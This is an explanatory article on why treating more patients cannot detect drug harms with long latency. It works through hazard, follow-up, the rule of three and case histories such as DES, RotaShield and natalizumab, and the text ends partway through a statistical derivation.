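# Why treating more people cannot replace waiting for late harms to appear

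## How treatment harms are found, and what latency means

Some medical treatments cause harms that appear only years after a patient is first treated, which limits how quickly anyone can learn whether a new treatment is safe. Treating more people at once uncovers rare harms sooner if they appear early, but a harm that takes ten years to appear cannot be found until about ten years have passed.

Suppose a drug causes liver failure in 1 person in 100,000, always within a month of the first dose, and a cancer in 1 person in 100, never within the first ten years. If a million people start the drug on the same day, about ten will have liver failure within a month, and somebody will probably notice. About 10,000 will eventually get the cancer, but after nine years none of them will have it yet. A trial of 3,000 people would very likely miss the liver failure, because the chance of even one case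 is about 3%. The same trial would be large enough to detect the cancer, with about 30 cases expected, but only if it went on long enough, which trials seldom do.

### Trials first, then general use

Before a drug goes on sale, its maker tests it in trials. These are usually randomised, meaning they assign participants by chance to the drug or to a placebo or another treatment, so a later difference between the groups probably comes from the drug. Companies design these trials mainly to show that the drug works. Singh and Loke (2012) point out in *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* that safety gets less attention. They judge randomised trials well suited to detecting harms that appear fairly soon after treatment starts and that are fairly common even in untreated people.

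After approval the drug reaches many more patients, including the old and the seriously ill, whom trials often leave out. Doctors and patients then send regulators reports of suspected reactions. About two thirds of the major drug-safety actions in a review of the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) work in 2009 relied on these spontaneous reports, according to Singh and Loke. For instance, regulators acted on the epilepsy drug felbamate after reports of aplastic anaemia, a failure of the bone marrow to make blood cells, came in at several times the rate in earlier comparison groups. The disease is so rare that a handful of cases among people taking one new drug stands out.

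Reports work much less well for a common illness that appears years after treatment. They don't show how many people took the drug, and they have no comparison group. A doctor who finds bowel cancer in a patient of 65 also has little reason to write to a regulator about tablets the patient took at 50.

An old teaching table in the FDA's *Clinical Therapeutics and the Recognition of Drug-Induced Disease* lists the weaknesses of trials before approval, with separate entries for small size and short duration. Trials generally include 3,000 to 4,000 people, so rare effects are "very difficult to detect". Effects that develop with long use, or that have a long latency, are "impossible to detect". The wording may be casual, but the distinction is real, because researchers running a small trial can still find a rare harm by chance, while those who stop after a year cannot observe a harm that begins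 in year ten.

Enrolling more people in a trial does not remove the limit set by how long they are followed. Rothman (2002), in *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects*, describes the 1954 trial of the Salk polio vaccine, in which hundreds of thousands of schoolchildren received the vaccine or a placebo and researchers followed them for one year. The trial was perhaps a hundred times the size of an ordinary drug trial, and large enough to find out whether the vaccine worked. But one year of follow-up could not provide direct information about harms that begin in the second year, however many children took part.

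### Hazard, follow-up and background rate

A risk can't be interpreted without knowing the period it covers. Rothman illustrates this with a hypothetical newspaper report that women of 60 have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. That figure would be far too high for the next week and too low for the rest of their lives. A claim that a drug harms 1 patient in 1,000 must also state the period in which the harm occurs.

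A rate that can change over time is useful for studying late harms. The *hazard* is the rate at which a harm occurs, at a given time since exposure, among people who have not yet had it. *Time since exposure* is counted from the day each person first received the treatment. Rothman compares this kind of rate to the speed of a car, which applies at an instant and can change a moment later, even though measuring it takes time. With the invented drug, the hazard of liver failure is above zero in the first month and zero afterwards, while the hazard of the cancer is zero for ten years and above zero after that. An average over the first two years would be accurate for those years but could not be used to predict the hazard in later years.

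*Follow-up* is how long researchers have observed a treated person after exposure. On any one day, patients on the same drug can have very different lengths of follow-up. The five invented people below are modeled on a diagram in Rothman's textbook.

| Person | First dose | What happened next | Follow-up on 1 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | January 2016 | Still under observation | 10 years |
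| Ben | January 2021 | Still under observation | 5 years |
| Chloe | January 2025 | Still under observation | 1 year |
| David | January 2016 | Moved away in January 2019; researchers lost touch | 3 years |
| Elena | January 2018 | Died in a car crash in January 2022 | 4 years |

The drug has been in use for ten years, but only Ana's record extends to the tenth year. The five records total 23 person-years (one person-year is one person observed for one year), and all the observation after year five comes from Ana. David started the drug when Ana did, but the researchers will not find out if he gets cancer in 2026. Elena died, so they cannot learn what the drug would have done to her later.

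Few drugs cause an illness that nobody gets otherwise, so researchers need the *background rate*, which is how often the illness occurs in comparable people who were not exposed. *Excess cases* are those above the number expected from the background rate. If 3,000 untreated people would have 60 heart attacks in a year and 3,000 similar treated people have 75, there are 15 excess cases. Researchers can't tell which 15 of the 75 are the excess cases, and chance alone might account for some of the difference.

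### The two parts of latency

*Latency* is the time from exposure to the detection of the harm it causes. It varies from person to person, often by decades, so a single figure such as "ten years" represents a range. In 1981 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman distinguished two parts of latency, a distinction that depends on a particular idea of what a cause is.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, treat a disease as the result of several causes that together complete a mechanism but need not act at the same time. In their example, a blow to the head permanently damages someone's balance, and many years later that person slips on an icy path and breaks a hip. The blow, the ice, the shoes, the wind and the missing handrail are all part of the mechanism, and the fracture happens when the last cause is in place. For a disease, that moment is the onset,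 by which they mean the earliest stage of the disease process, well before any symptoms.

The *induction period* runs from the action of the cause to that onset. The *latent period* runs from the onset to detection. So, for each person who comes to harm:

latency = induction period + latent period

An induction period therefore applies to a particular cause of a particular disease. It lasted years for the blow to the head and about a second for the ice, so Rothman denied that any disease has a long or short induction period in itself.

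In practice, researchers usually observe only the sum. The National Academies' *Evaluation of Latent and Presumptive Periods*, a chapter of a 2004 American report on herbicides and cancer in Vietnam veterans, explains why. Unless an early lesion marks its start, a disease begins with no visible sign, and it has usually been developing for some time before a doctor finds it. Researchers know roughly when exposure started and when the disease was diagnosed, so they measure the time between the two.

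Jacquez, Meliker and Kaufmann (*In search of induction and latency periods*, 2007) faced the same problem with 374 cases of bladder cancer in Michigan. They treated both periods as unobservable and tried a range of values. Cases clustered in place and time when they assumed an induction period of about 5 years and a further lag of about 19.5 years, but they warned that uneven sampling might explain the clusters.

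The terms are inconsistent. The National Academies call the whole interval the latent period, while Gerstman (2011), in *Causal Concepts*, follows Rothman and calls it the empirical induction period. For infections it is called the incubation period, but "latent period" means the time until an infected person can infect others, as Nishiura (2007) explains in *Early efforts in modeling the incubation period of infectious diseases*. The plain word "latency" is the safest choice for the whole interval.

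The split matters because better detection can shorten only the latent period. The National Academies observe that screening, access to doctors and people's willingness to put up with symptoms all affect how long a disease goes unnoticed once it exists. Suppose a tumour begins eight years after the first dose and causes symptoms after twelve. A perfect scan every year would find it around year eight or nine, three or four years sooner than symptoms would. In year three, the scan would find nothing, even in a million patients, because no tumour would exist yet, and that result could easily be mistaken for evidence of safety.

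Sometimes a treatment changes how soon doctors find a disease. When studies linked oestrogen therapy to cancer of the womb lining, Horwitz and Feinstein suggested that oestrogen caused bleeding, which led women to see doctors, who then found cancers that would otherwise have surfaced later. If so, the apparent risk should have been greatest in women who had only recently started treatment. But among recent users, the association was the same whether they had taken oestrogen for a short or a long time. Rothman and Greenland take this to refute the suggestion for all but a small fraction of cases.

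### What the atomic-bomb survivors showed

Latency is hard to measure when people start a treatment on different dates and keep taking it. The atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, by contrast, delivered most of their radiation within seconds, so all the survivors were exposed at almost the same time. Researchers have followed about 120,000 people, some of them unexposed, since 1950 and have lost touch with only 0.07% of them (Kamiya, Sakata and Rajaraman, 2025, *Eight decades of research on the long-term health effects of radiation*).

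Kamiya and colleagues report that an excess of leukaemia deaths appeared among atomic bomb survivors about two years after the bombings, peaked after six to eight years and then fell quickly. Wakeford and Laurier (2025), in *The importance of data from the atomic bomb survivors*, date the first cases to 1947 and put the peak slightly earlier, in 1950–52. The cohort lacks data for the first five years, so the timing of the earliest cases is the least certain. Excess deaths from solid cancers, meaning tumours of organs such as the stomach, lung and breast, began to show only about ten years after the bombings. Both harms came from the same radiation in the same people, but a study that stopped in 1950 would have found the leukaemia and missed the solid cancers.

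The cohort reports took even longer to show this. The first, in 1962, confirmed the leukaemia but found no other effect on death rates. By 1965, the third had also found an excess of deaths from solid cancer.

Not all of that delay was latency, though. The first two reports covered only part of the cohort, according to *Japanese Legacy Cohorts*, a history of the studies. The background rate mattered too. A review in the mid-1960s found the excess of other fatal cancers about equal in number to the excess of leukaemia, Wakeford and Laurier explain, but those cancers are far more common anyway, so the same number of extra deaths made a much smaller percentage increase. More survivors under observation would probably have brought the solid cancers to light somewhat earlier, but not in 1946. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose recommendations underlie radiation limits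 in much of the world, used a minimum latency of five years for solid cancers in its 2007 risk models. (*Minimum latency* is the shortest time in which an exposure can produce a given harm.)

Longer follow-up also helped raise the estimate of harm. The Commission's 1990 figure for the lifetime risk of fatal cancer was three to four times its 1977 figure, partly because researchers had followed the survivors for longer and partly because they had recalculated the doses. The upper end of the latency range rose too. Gerstman, citing research from 1959, gives the induction period of leukaemia after Hiroshima as 2 to more than 12 years, but nobody in 1959 could have observed survivors for much more than 13 years. Kamiya and colleagues report excess leukaemia deaths more than 50 years after exposure.

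### Where the delay comes from

Some harms appear late because the disease develops in several steps. In the National Academies' model of cancer, a lasting genetic change first turns a normal cell into an "initiated" one. That cell then multiplies into a visible cluster, often benign and still reversible, and further changes may turn the cluster malignant. Each step takes time, and many studies of workers have accordingly found that industrial chemicals have a stronger effect on cancer 10 to 20 years after exposure begins than in the first 10 years.

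A chemical that acts on a late step in the development of cancer can cause a tumour sooner. This mattered in a trial of the diabetes drug pioglitazone. According to Singh and Loke, the investigators counted 14 bladder tumours in the drug group and 6 in the placebo group, then excluded the 11 that had appeared within a year because they considered that too early for the drug to have caused them. That left 6 against 3, which is very weak evidence of harm. Singh and Loke object that a year may be long enough if the drug speeds up a cancer already under way. If the early tumours are included and one benign tumour is removed, the count is 14 against 5, a risk 2.8 times as high, with an uncertainty range from 1.02 to 7.85. These numbers are too small to prove much on their own, but the assumption about minimum latency had excluded more than half of the tumours.

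Harm can also be delayed because a substance builds up or stays in the body. Dioxin, the contaminant of most concern in the Vietnam herbicides, has a half-life in people of about 7.5 years, so roughly a quarter of it remains after 15. Even a brief contact can therefore expose the body for years, and disease may begin well after the contact ended. In one experiment that the National Academies cite, researchers found an increase in abnormal changes in the lining of the lungs in rats given dioxin for 60 weeks, but not in rats given it for 30 weeks and then kept without it for another 30. Both groups had reached the same time since first exposure, so time alone was not enough to cause the changes, which seem to have needed the longer treatment or the larger total dose. When a patient takes a daily tablet, time and total dose increase together, and researchers often cannot tell which is causing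 the harm.

Other harms appear only when the exposed person reaches a certain stage of life. For decades from the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women DES (diethylstilbestrol), a synthetic oestrogen, to prevent miscarriage, but it did not work. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston noticed a rare vaginal cancer, clear-cell adenocarcinoma, in young women. The Clinical Times' *Diethylstilbestrol (DES) and Vaginal Clear-Cell Adenocarcinoma* gives the ages of the first eight patients as 15 to 22 and notes that doctors had previously seen the tumour almost only in women over 50. The 1971 study that linked the cancer to DES compared just 8 patients with 32 women without the cancer, as Nelson recounts in an article for the US National Cancer Institute. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, a far higher share than among the other women's mothers. The International Agency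 for Research on Cancer (IARC) has since judged the evidence sufficient to call DES a cause of this cancer.

Eight patients were enough to reveal the harm because the background rate at that age was close to zero. In the United States alone, DES reached roughly 2 to 4 million mothers and their children, perhaps more. But in 1955 the daughters from the post-war pregnancies were still young children, and examining every one of them would have turned up almost no cases of this cancer, possibly none. Rothman uses these daughters as an example of a risk that rises faster and faster as people approach the end of a typical induction time.

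It is less certain why the cancers took so long to appear. One conjecture at the time was that DES altered cells in the fetus and that the hormones of puberty then drove those cells towards cancer. That would fit the hip-fracture pattern, because one cause would act before birth and another some 12 years later. The timing of the cases cannot confirm this, because a daughter's age nearly equals her time since exposure, and slow-growing tumours would produce cases at about the same ages.

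In the mothers, DES may have had a much longer latency. Baum and Henderson discuss a study that followed women who had taken the drug, and others who had not, for 40 years. Breast cancer was about twice as common in the women who had taken it, but no excess appeared in the first twenty-odd years. This finding is weaker than the one in the daughters, because some other studies found no increase in breast cancer among the mothers, and one from 2001 found a modest association.

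## What larger numbers of patients reveal

The number of patients needed to find a rare, early harm depends mostly on how common the same illness is among people who never had the treatment.

### The chance of seeing at least one case

Suppose a drug causes an illness in a fraction p of the people who take it, within the time for which researchers follow them, and nobody gets the illness otherwise. Each patient escapes with probability 1 − p. If one patient's illness has no bearing on another's, all N patients escape with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one case is:

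1 − (1 − p)^N

With 3,000 patients and a risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − 0.9999^3,000, or about 26%. The table gives this chance for other risks and group sizes.

| True risk during follow-up | 3,000 patients | 30,000 patients | 3 million patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 26% | 95% | Almost certain |
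| 1 in 100,000 | 3% | 26% | Almost certain |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.3% | 3% | 95% |

The chance reaches 95% when the expected number of cases is three. This leads to a shortcut for the opposite situation, in which researchers have seen no cases and want to know how large the risk could still be. They look for the value of p at which a group of N people would have no cases only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05

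Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/N. Under this *rule of three*, if none of N people has the harm, the 95% upper limit on the risk is about 3/N. With no cases among 3,000 people, the limit is about 1 in 1,000. With no cases among 30,000 people it falls to about 1 in 10,000, and with none among 3 million, to about 1 in a million.

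Beasley and Tamura, in *What We Know and Do Not Know by Conventional Statistical Standards*, give the example of 1,000 patients without a single case. The upper limit on the risk is then about 1 in 333, not 1 in 1,000 as someone might conclude. If the risk were 1 in 1,000, a group of that size would have no cases 37% of the time. Beasley and Tamura add that the shortcut for calculating this limit works only when there are no cases and the group has at least about a hundred people.

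The limit also applies only to the period of follow-up. Following 3 million people for a month without seeing a case puts no limit on the risk in the tenth year.

### When untreated people get the same illness

Seeing one case takes far fewer patients than showing that the drug caused it. Beasley and Tamura worked out what a randomised trial would need if a drug harmed 1 patient in 1,000 and nobody on placebo ever had the same illness. About 3,000 patients on the drug would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. But five cases against none, with 5,000 patients in each group, would not be statistically significant by the usual standard. Six against none, with 6,000 in each group, would just meet it. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the trial would need 7,905 patients in each group, which they consider a practical impossibility for psychiatric drugs.

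That case is easy because any illness in the drug group is suspicious. Extra heart attacks are harder to detect because some patients have heart attacks without the drug. Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues use the diabetes drug rosiglitazone as an example in *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*. In a 2007 pooled analysis of trials, the risk of a heart attack was about 36 per 10,000 patients in the comparison groups, and rosiglitazone raised the odds by an estimated 43%, or about 15 extra heart attacks per 10,000 patients. A single trial would need about 30,000 patients in each group to detect that increase. This harm is about one and a half times as frequent as the one in Beasley and Tamura's example, but detecting it takes nearly four times as many patients.

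The reason is chance variation. Two groups of similar patients on the same treatment will rarely have exactly the same number of heart attacks, and the more heart attacks there are, the larger the gap between the groups tends to be. An excess has to stand out from that gap. If the background risk is b and the drug adds a much smaller risk e, an 80% chance of detecting the excess takes roughly this many patients in each group:

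16 × b / e²

Halving the excess therefore quadruples the number of patients needed. Suppose a drug gives 1 extra patient in 10,000 an illness that 1 in 100 would get anyway. By the formula, detecting that excess requires 16 million patients per group. Even with 3 million in each group, researchers would expect about 30,300 cases against 30,000, a difference of 300, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 250.

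No trial will randomise 32 million people. Health records of ordinary treatment can cover that many, but a 1% difference between the groups could easily arise because the people taking the drug were slightly older or saw their doctors more often. Adding more records of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove that bias.

### Bowel obstruction and blood clots after vaccination

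Giving the first US rotavirus vaccine to large numbers of infants revealed a harm that the trials could not establish. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants, and the FDA licensed the vaccine, RotaShield, on 31 August 1998. The harm was intussusception, in which one part of the bowel folds into the next and blocks it. In the trials before licensing, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed it, against 1 of 4,633 in the comparison groups. Chance could easily have produced this difference, so the manufacturer listed the obstruction as a possible side effect and official advisers asked for monitoring.

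The manufacturer estimated that infants had received about 1.5 million doses of rotavirus vaccine by 1 June 1999, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used that figure to calculate how many cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction, to expect. According to CDC's *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, the national vaccine reporting system had received 15 reports of the condition by 7 July. In 12 of them, symptoms began within a week of a dose.

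The 15 reported cases were no more than CDC expected by chance. Before the vaccine existed, hospitals in New York admitted infants with intussusception, a bowel obstruction, at a rate of 51 per 100,000 infant-years. One week after each of 1.5 million doses adds up to about 29,000 infant-years, so 14 to 16 infants would have had an obstruction in those weeks even if the vaccine were harmless. But doctors report only some of the cases they see, so the true number was probably well above 15. The number of reports was also suspicious because the same system had received only four reports of intussusception involving other vaccines in the previous eight years, according to a later CDC review, *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception*.

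Early results from Minnesota and a health plan in northern California also suggested a higher rate after vaccination, although the numbers were tiny. In California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times that in unvaccinated infants, with an uncertainty range from 0.7 to 50. CDC recommended suspending the vaccine on 16 July 1999, less than 11 months after licensing.

Larger studies then confirmed that the vaccine caused the obstruction. One compared 429 infants who had the obstruction with 1,763 who did not, and estimated that the first dose multiplied the risk by 37 between the third and seventh days after vaccination. Another used the records of 463,277 children, 56,253 of them vaccinated, and estimated a 30-fold increase over the same period. The vaccine caused about one extra case for every 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants, and the manufacturer recalled it in October 1999.

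At that frequency, the 10,054 vaccinated infants in the original trials would have had one or two extra cases. The five cases in the trials may not even have been an early sign of the problem. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* notes that all five followed a second or third dose, whereas the later investigations found the greatest risk after the first dose and no increase after the third.

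The short delay between vaccination and intussusception helped investigators detect the harm as much as the number of doses did. Between 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 3,000 infants have an intussusception before their first birthday anyway. One or two extra cases per 10,000 infants would raise that first-year risk by roughly 20% to 60%. But the extra cases fell within a few days of vaccination, when few would have occurred by chance, so investigators could see a risk 30 or more times as high as normal in those days. If a harm emerges gradually between the tenth and thirtieth years, researchers must pick it out from two decades of background cases. In a later review, CDC credited the discovery partly to how soon the obstruction followed the dose and said that harms with a delayed onset are harder to evaluate.

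In 2021, vaccinating millions of people also revealed a much rarer harm among recipients of two COVID-19 vaccines that use a modified adenovirus to carry genetic instructions into cells. A few developed blood clots in unusual places, such as the veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the blood cells that help clots form. On 7 April, the European Medicines Agency concluded that the AstraZeneca vaccine could cause this combination. Its experts had reviewed 62 reports of clots in the brain's veins and 24 of clots in abdominal veins, when about 25 million people in Europe had received the vaccine.

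Six days later, US health agencies recommended pausing use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, about six weeks after its authorisation. They had found six cases after more than 6.8 million doses, all with symptoms that began 6 to 13 days after vaccination. By the time they lifted the pause on 23 April, they knew of 15 cases after about 8 million doses, or roughly 1 in 530,000. By the rule of three, about 1.6 million people would need to be vaccinated for a 95% chance of at least one case at that frequency. Six patients were enough to cause alarm because clots in the brain's veins together with low platelets are so unusual, much as eight patients had been enough for DES.

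### Person-years and the constant hazard

Patients are rarely followed for the same length of time, so researchers often add up person-years, as the CDC did with the weeks after each dose of RotaShield. Martin explains in *Incidence Rate Using Person-Time* that 100 person-years could come from 100 people followed for one year, 50 for two years or 200 for six months.

The combinations are interchangeable only if the hazard is constant, meaning that people who are still healthy fall ill at the same rate however long ago they started treatment. Suppose, for example, that drug A causes 5 cases of an illness per 1,000 person-years from the first day, while drug B causes none for five years and then 10 per 1,000 person-years. In this invented example, nobody gets the illness for any other reason, and the rates leave out the small correction for people who have already fallen ill.

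| Follow-up | Person-years | Expected cases, drug A | Expected cases, drug B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people for 1 year | 1,000 | 5 | 0 |
| 100 people for 10 years | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 million people for 1 year | 1 million | 5,000 | 0 |

With drug A, it makes no difference whether researchers follow 1,000 people for one year or 100 people for ten. With drug B, the one-year study finds no cases and the ten-year study finds five, although both cover 1,000 person-years. The last row matters most for mass treatment. A million people take drug B for a year, none falls ill, and the rule of three puts the upper limit on the hazard at 3 cases per million person-years. That limit is correct for the first year, but the true hazard in the sixth year is more than 3,000 times as high.

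### The dispute over events per person-year

In a 1995 *BMJ* article, Windeler and Lange called events per person-year "a dubious concept", partly because of repeat events. If one patient has six asthma attacks, a researcher who adds up attacks may treat them as six independent pieces of evidence, even though some people are more prone to attacks than others. Windeler and Lange preferred to count the patients who had at least one event.

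Glynn and Buring (1996), in *Ways of measuring rates of recurrent events*, agreed that treating such events as independent is a mistake, but thought discarding them was the wrong remedy. They used a trial in which 153 elderly women drank either cranberry juice or a similar drink without cranberry, and gave monthly urine samples. First episodes of bacteria and white cells in the urine were about equally common in the two groups, at 10.2 and 12.5 per 100 person-months. Across all samples, however, 15% were positive in the cranberry group and 28% in the other, mainly because the women drinking cranberry juice recovered sooner. The difference remained after suitable statistical methods accounted for each woman giving several samples.

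This argument matters for asthma attacks and infections, but little for a first cancer diagnosis, which each patient can have only once.

Windeler and Lange also objected that events per person-year do not show whether a few people were followed for a long time or many were followed briefly. This is the problem with drug B, and it arises even when researchers count each patient only once. Vandenbroucke (2003), in *Continuing controversies over "risks and rates"*, replied that the method can deal with this. The statistician William Farr had shown how in 1838, when he divided the course of smallpox into 14 stages and calculated separate rates of death and recovery for each. A researcher studying drug B could likewise report one rate for years one to five and another for years six to ten.

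Defenders and critics of incidence rates give similar practical advice. Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2012), in *Incidence rates in dynamic populations*, warn that 10 people followed for 100 years will usually have a different death rate from 1,000 people followed for one year, and they tell researchers to divide follow-up into shorter periods whenever the rate is likely to change. Kraemer (2009), in *Events per person-time (incidence rate)*, is more critical. She accepts that the measure works well when hazards are constant but argues that they seldom are in medicine. When hazards change, she argues, comparing two groups this way can mislead even if everyone has the same planned follow-up. She recommends survival analysis, a family of methods that track when each event happens.

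The defence is right about the measure, but dividing up the follow-up helps only with periods that researchers have observed. If they split the million person-years from the first year of drug B into months or even days, they would learn more about that year but nothing about the sixth.

Comparing cases per person-year can also mislead when the hazard changes over time and one group is followed longer than the other. For example, an illness may become more common with each year of follow-up even though the drug being studied is harmless. If researchers follow the treated patients for ten years and the untreated patients for five, the treated group will have more cases per person-year, and the drug will look dangerous. Following the untreated group longer could make a dangerous drug look safe.

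Bender and Beckmann, in *Limitations of the incidence density ratio as approximation of the hazard ratio*, tested how much this can distort a comparison. They simulated 7,308 kinds of trial, 1,000 times each, with hazards that rose or fell over time. They counted only first events, so repeat events could not have affected the results. They compared the ratio of events per person-year in each simulated trial with the true hazard ratio, and checked how often the usual 95% uncertainty range contained the true value.

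When both groups had equal follow-up and no more than 25% of the control group had the event, the range contained the true value at least 91% of the time, close to the intended 95%. Unequal follow-up made the range less reliable. In one set of simulations, the control group's follow-up was only 10% shorter, but the range contained the true value only 82% to 86% of the time when trials were large, the hazard rose steeply and 30% of the control group had the event. Bender and Beckmann advise against using the measure at all if the control group has less than half the follow-up of the treated group. If it has between 50% and 90%, they would use the measure only for events that affect no more than 1% of the control group.

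Such gaps occur in real trials. In a trial of the prostate cancer drug enzalutamide, the typical patient on the drug had 17.1 months of safety follow-up and the typical patient on placebo had only 5.4, because patients on placebo stopped treatment sooner.

The reassuring result for equal follow-up may not hold for late harms. Bender and Beckmann let the hazards change over time but assumed that the treatment multiplied the hazard by the same factor at every moment. A drug that has no effect on cancer for ten years and then doubles the risk breaks that assumption. The average hazard ratio over, say, 12 years would be between one and two, which is too high for the first ten years and too low for the last two. Kraemer's more general warning applies here.

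### A risk that rose with each year of treatment

Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, is a real example of a treatment whose hazard changes over time. Patients usually receive it as an infusion about once a month. The drug can allow the JC virus, which is common and normally harmless, to attack the brain. The resulting infection, progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), often leaves people severely disabled and can kill them.

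The FDA approved natalizumab in November 2004, and the manufacturers suspended sales in February 2005 after learning of the first cases of progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML). In *Evaluation of Patients Treated with Natalizumab for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, Yousry and colleagues (2006) looked for further cases among about 3,100 people who had taken the drug in trials. They confirmed the three known cases and found no others, so they estimated the risk at about 1 in 1,000 after an average of 18 months of treatment. Sales resumed in 2006 with safety restrictions.

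*Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, published by Bloomgren and colleagues in 2012, reported 212 confirmed cases among 99,571 treated patients by the end of that February. There were now enough cases to compare risk by length of treatment. Among patients who had antibodies to the JC virus and had not previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, the risk was 0.56 per 1,000 during the first 24 months of treatment. During months 25 to 48, it was 4.6 per 1,000, about eight times as high.

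Large numbers of patients were essential because a study of 3,000 people could not have measured risks this small with any precision. But many of those patients also had to have been on the drug for more than two years. If 100,000 similar patients had all started on the same day and researchers had analysed the results at 24 months, their estimate of the risk would have been good for that period but badly misleading about the next two years.

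Unlike a single exposure that causes harm after a long delay, natalizumab treatment involves repeated infusions, so the length of treatment and the total dose rise together, as with a daily tablet. The figures show that the risk increased with longer treatment, but not whether someone who stopped after six infusions would face a similar increase two years later.

### Numbers and duration in drug regulation

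Since 1995, regulators have set separate minimum requirements for the number of patients treated and the length of treatment. The guideline, E1, came from the body now called the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. It applies to drugs for the long-term treatment of conditions that are not life-threatening. The United States adopted it in March 1995 (FDA, *The Extent of Population Exposure Required to Assess Clinical Safety*, 1995), and the European Union followed in June.

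The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995) puts the number of people who will take a drug before approval at about 1,500, including those who take it only briefly. Usually 300 to 600 of them should take it for six months, and at least 100 for a year. The guideline's reasoning is that most side effects first appear within a few months, but some serious ones may appear only after six. It also states that information about how side effects vary with length of treatment is incomplete, and that the number of patients to follow for a year is largely a matter of judgement.

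If none of 100 people has a serious side effect during the year, then by the rule of three the true one-year risk is probably no more than 3%. That limit is loose. A drug that seriously harmed 2% of patients in their first year would have about a 13% chance of causing no such cases among 100 people. It would then harm 20,000 of the first million who took it.

E1 calls for a "larger and/or longer-term safety data base" when animal studies, related drugs or a drug's known properties suggest that harms may develop late. Only a longer study could detect a harm that began after the planned follow-up.

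Duijnhoven and colleagues reviewed 200 new medicines that the European Union approved between 2000 and 2010. Excluding drugs for rare diseases, the median number of people studied before approval was 1,708. A similar survey of successful British applications from 1987 to 1989 found a median of 1,480, so the number had grown only slightly in two decades.

For the 84 medicines meant for long-term use, the median number of people studied was higher, at 2,338, and 67 of the medicines met the recommendation for twelve months of treatment. But only 25 were studied in more than 1,000 people for at least a year. For the others, the public assessment reports gave a lower figure or did not give one. A company can therefore study several thousand people and still have very little data on the second year of treatment.

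The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists E1 as current. The Swiss regulator Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* (2026) mentions no revision of E1 in its summary of ICH's June 2026 meeting in Rio de Janeiro. The Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) has a working group on the long-term safety of medicines, which was still drafting its report that month, according to CIOMS's *Newsletter # 54* (2026).

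Duijnhoven and colleagues would like companies to study 1,000 to 1,500 people long-term before approval, although they recognise that larger requirements could delay new medicines. If 1,500 people took a drug for a year without a serious side effect, the upper limit on the one-year risk would fall from 3% to 0.2%. That would be a substantial improvement, but the limit would still cover only the first year.

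## Why no number of patients shows what happens after the longest follow-up

The one-year Salk vaccine trial could not show what happened in the second year, and longer trials have the same kind of limit. The argument for this is short:

1. The hazard of a treatment can change with time since exposure.
2. When T years have passed since the first person received the treatment, nobody has more than T years of follow-up.
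3. Observations give direct information only about times since exposure at which somebody was under observation.

So the data alone leave the hazard after T years open, whatever the number of patients.

Hazards can change over time. The risk from natalizumab rose about eightfold after two years, and the failure rates of implants can rise too. Holappa, Kettunen and colleagues (2022) reviewed 253 metal-on-metal hip replacements of a single type and estimated that 89.6% survived ten years and 82.9% survived 14. About 1.1% therefore failed per year in the first ten years and 1.9% per year in the next four, although the later figure is less certain because the median follow-up was only 11.5 years. There could be a biological reason to doubt that a particular drug behaves like this, such as a single dose leaving the body within a day, but adding patients to a one-year trial would do little to strengthen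 that argument.

Follow-up can't be longer than T, the time since the first person was treated. People sometimes encountered the same substance years before it became a treatment, and T should then be counted from that earlier exposure.

The main point open to dispute is what "direct" means. A blood test in the first year may well be relevant to what happens in the fifteenth, but only if the early result is connected to the later harm, and that connection needs its own evidence.

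### Two drugs with the same record

Suppose one drug never harms anyone, and another harms nobody for ten years and then harms 5% of the remaining healthy patients each year. A billion people all start taking the same one of these drugs on the same day, and nobody knows which one it is. Nine years later, the drug has harmed none of them.

The probability of this result was 1 whether they took the safe drug or the delayed drug. Dividing one probability by the other gives the *likelihood ratio*, which measures how strongly the data favour one explanation over another. Here it is 1, so the data give no evidence about which drug they took, and it would also have been 1 with ten patients. If the billion people are on the delayed drug, it will harm about 50 million of them in the eleventh year, and about 400 million by the end of the twentieth.

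Following a hundred patients for 12 years would be enough to distinguish the two drugs. On the delayed drug, each patient would have a 0.95², or about 90%, chance of getting through years 11 and 12 unharmed. The chance that all hundred would do so is about 1 in 28,500. If all hundred are still well, the likelihood ratio is therefore about 28,500 to 1 in favour of the safe drug.

The result does not depend on an empty record. Write h(t) for the hazard at time t, and H(t) for the hazard added up from the first dose to time t. A patient who falls ill at time t contributes this factor to the probability of the data:

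h(t) × e^(−H(t))

A patient who is still well when last observed, at time c, contributes the factor e^(−H(c)). Multiplying the factors for all the patients gives the probability of the record. No t or c is greater than T, so the hazard after T does not appear in the product. If two treatments have the same hazard up to T, the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, even if thousands of patients fell ill by then.

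A very large population may include some unusually early cases, but these can help only if the hazard rises before T.

### How many people have reached each year

More generally, information about the hazard at time t grows with the number of people still under observation at t. If Y people are under observation for a short period w around that time, researchers can expect h(t) × Y × w cases. The statistical information about h(t), meaning one divided by the variance of the best estimate, is:

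Y × w / h(t)

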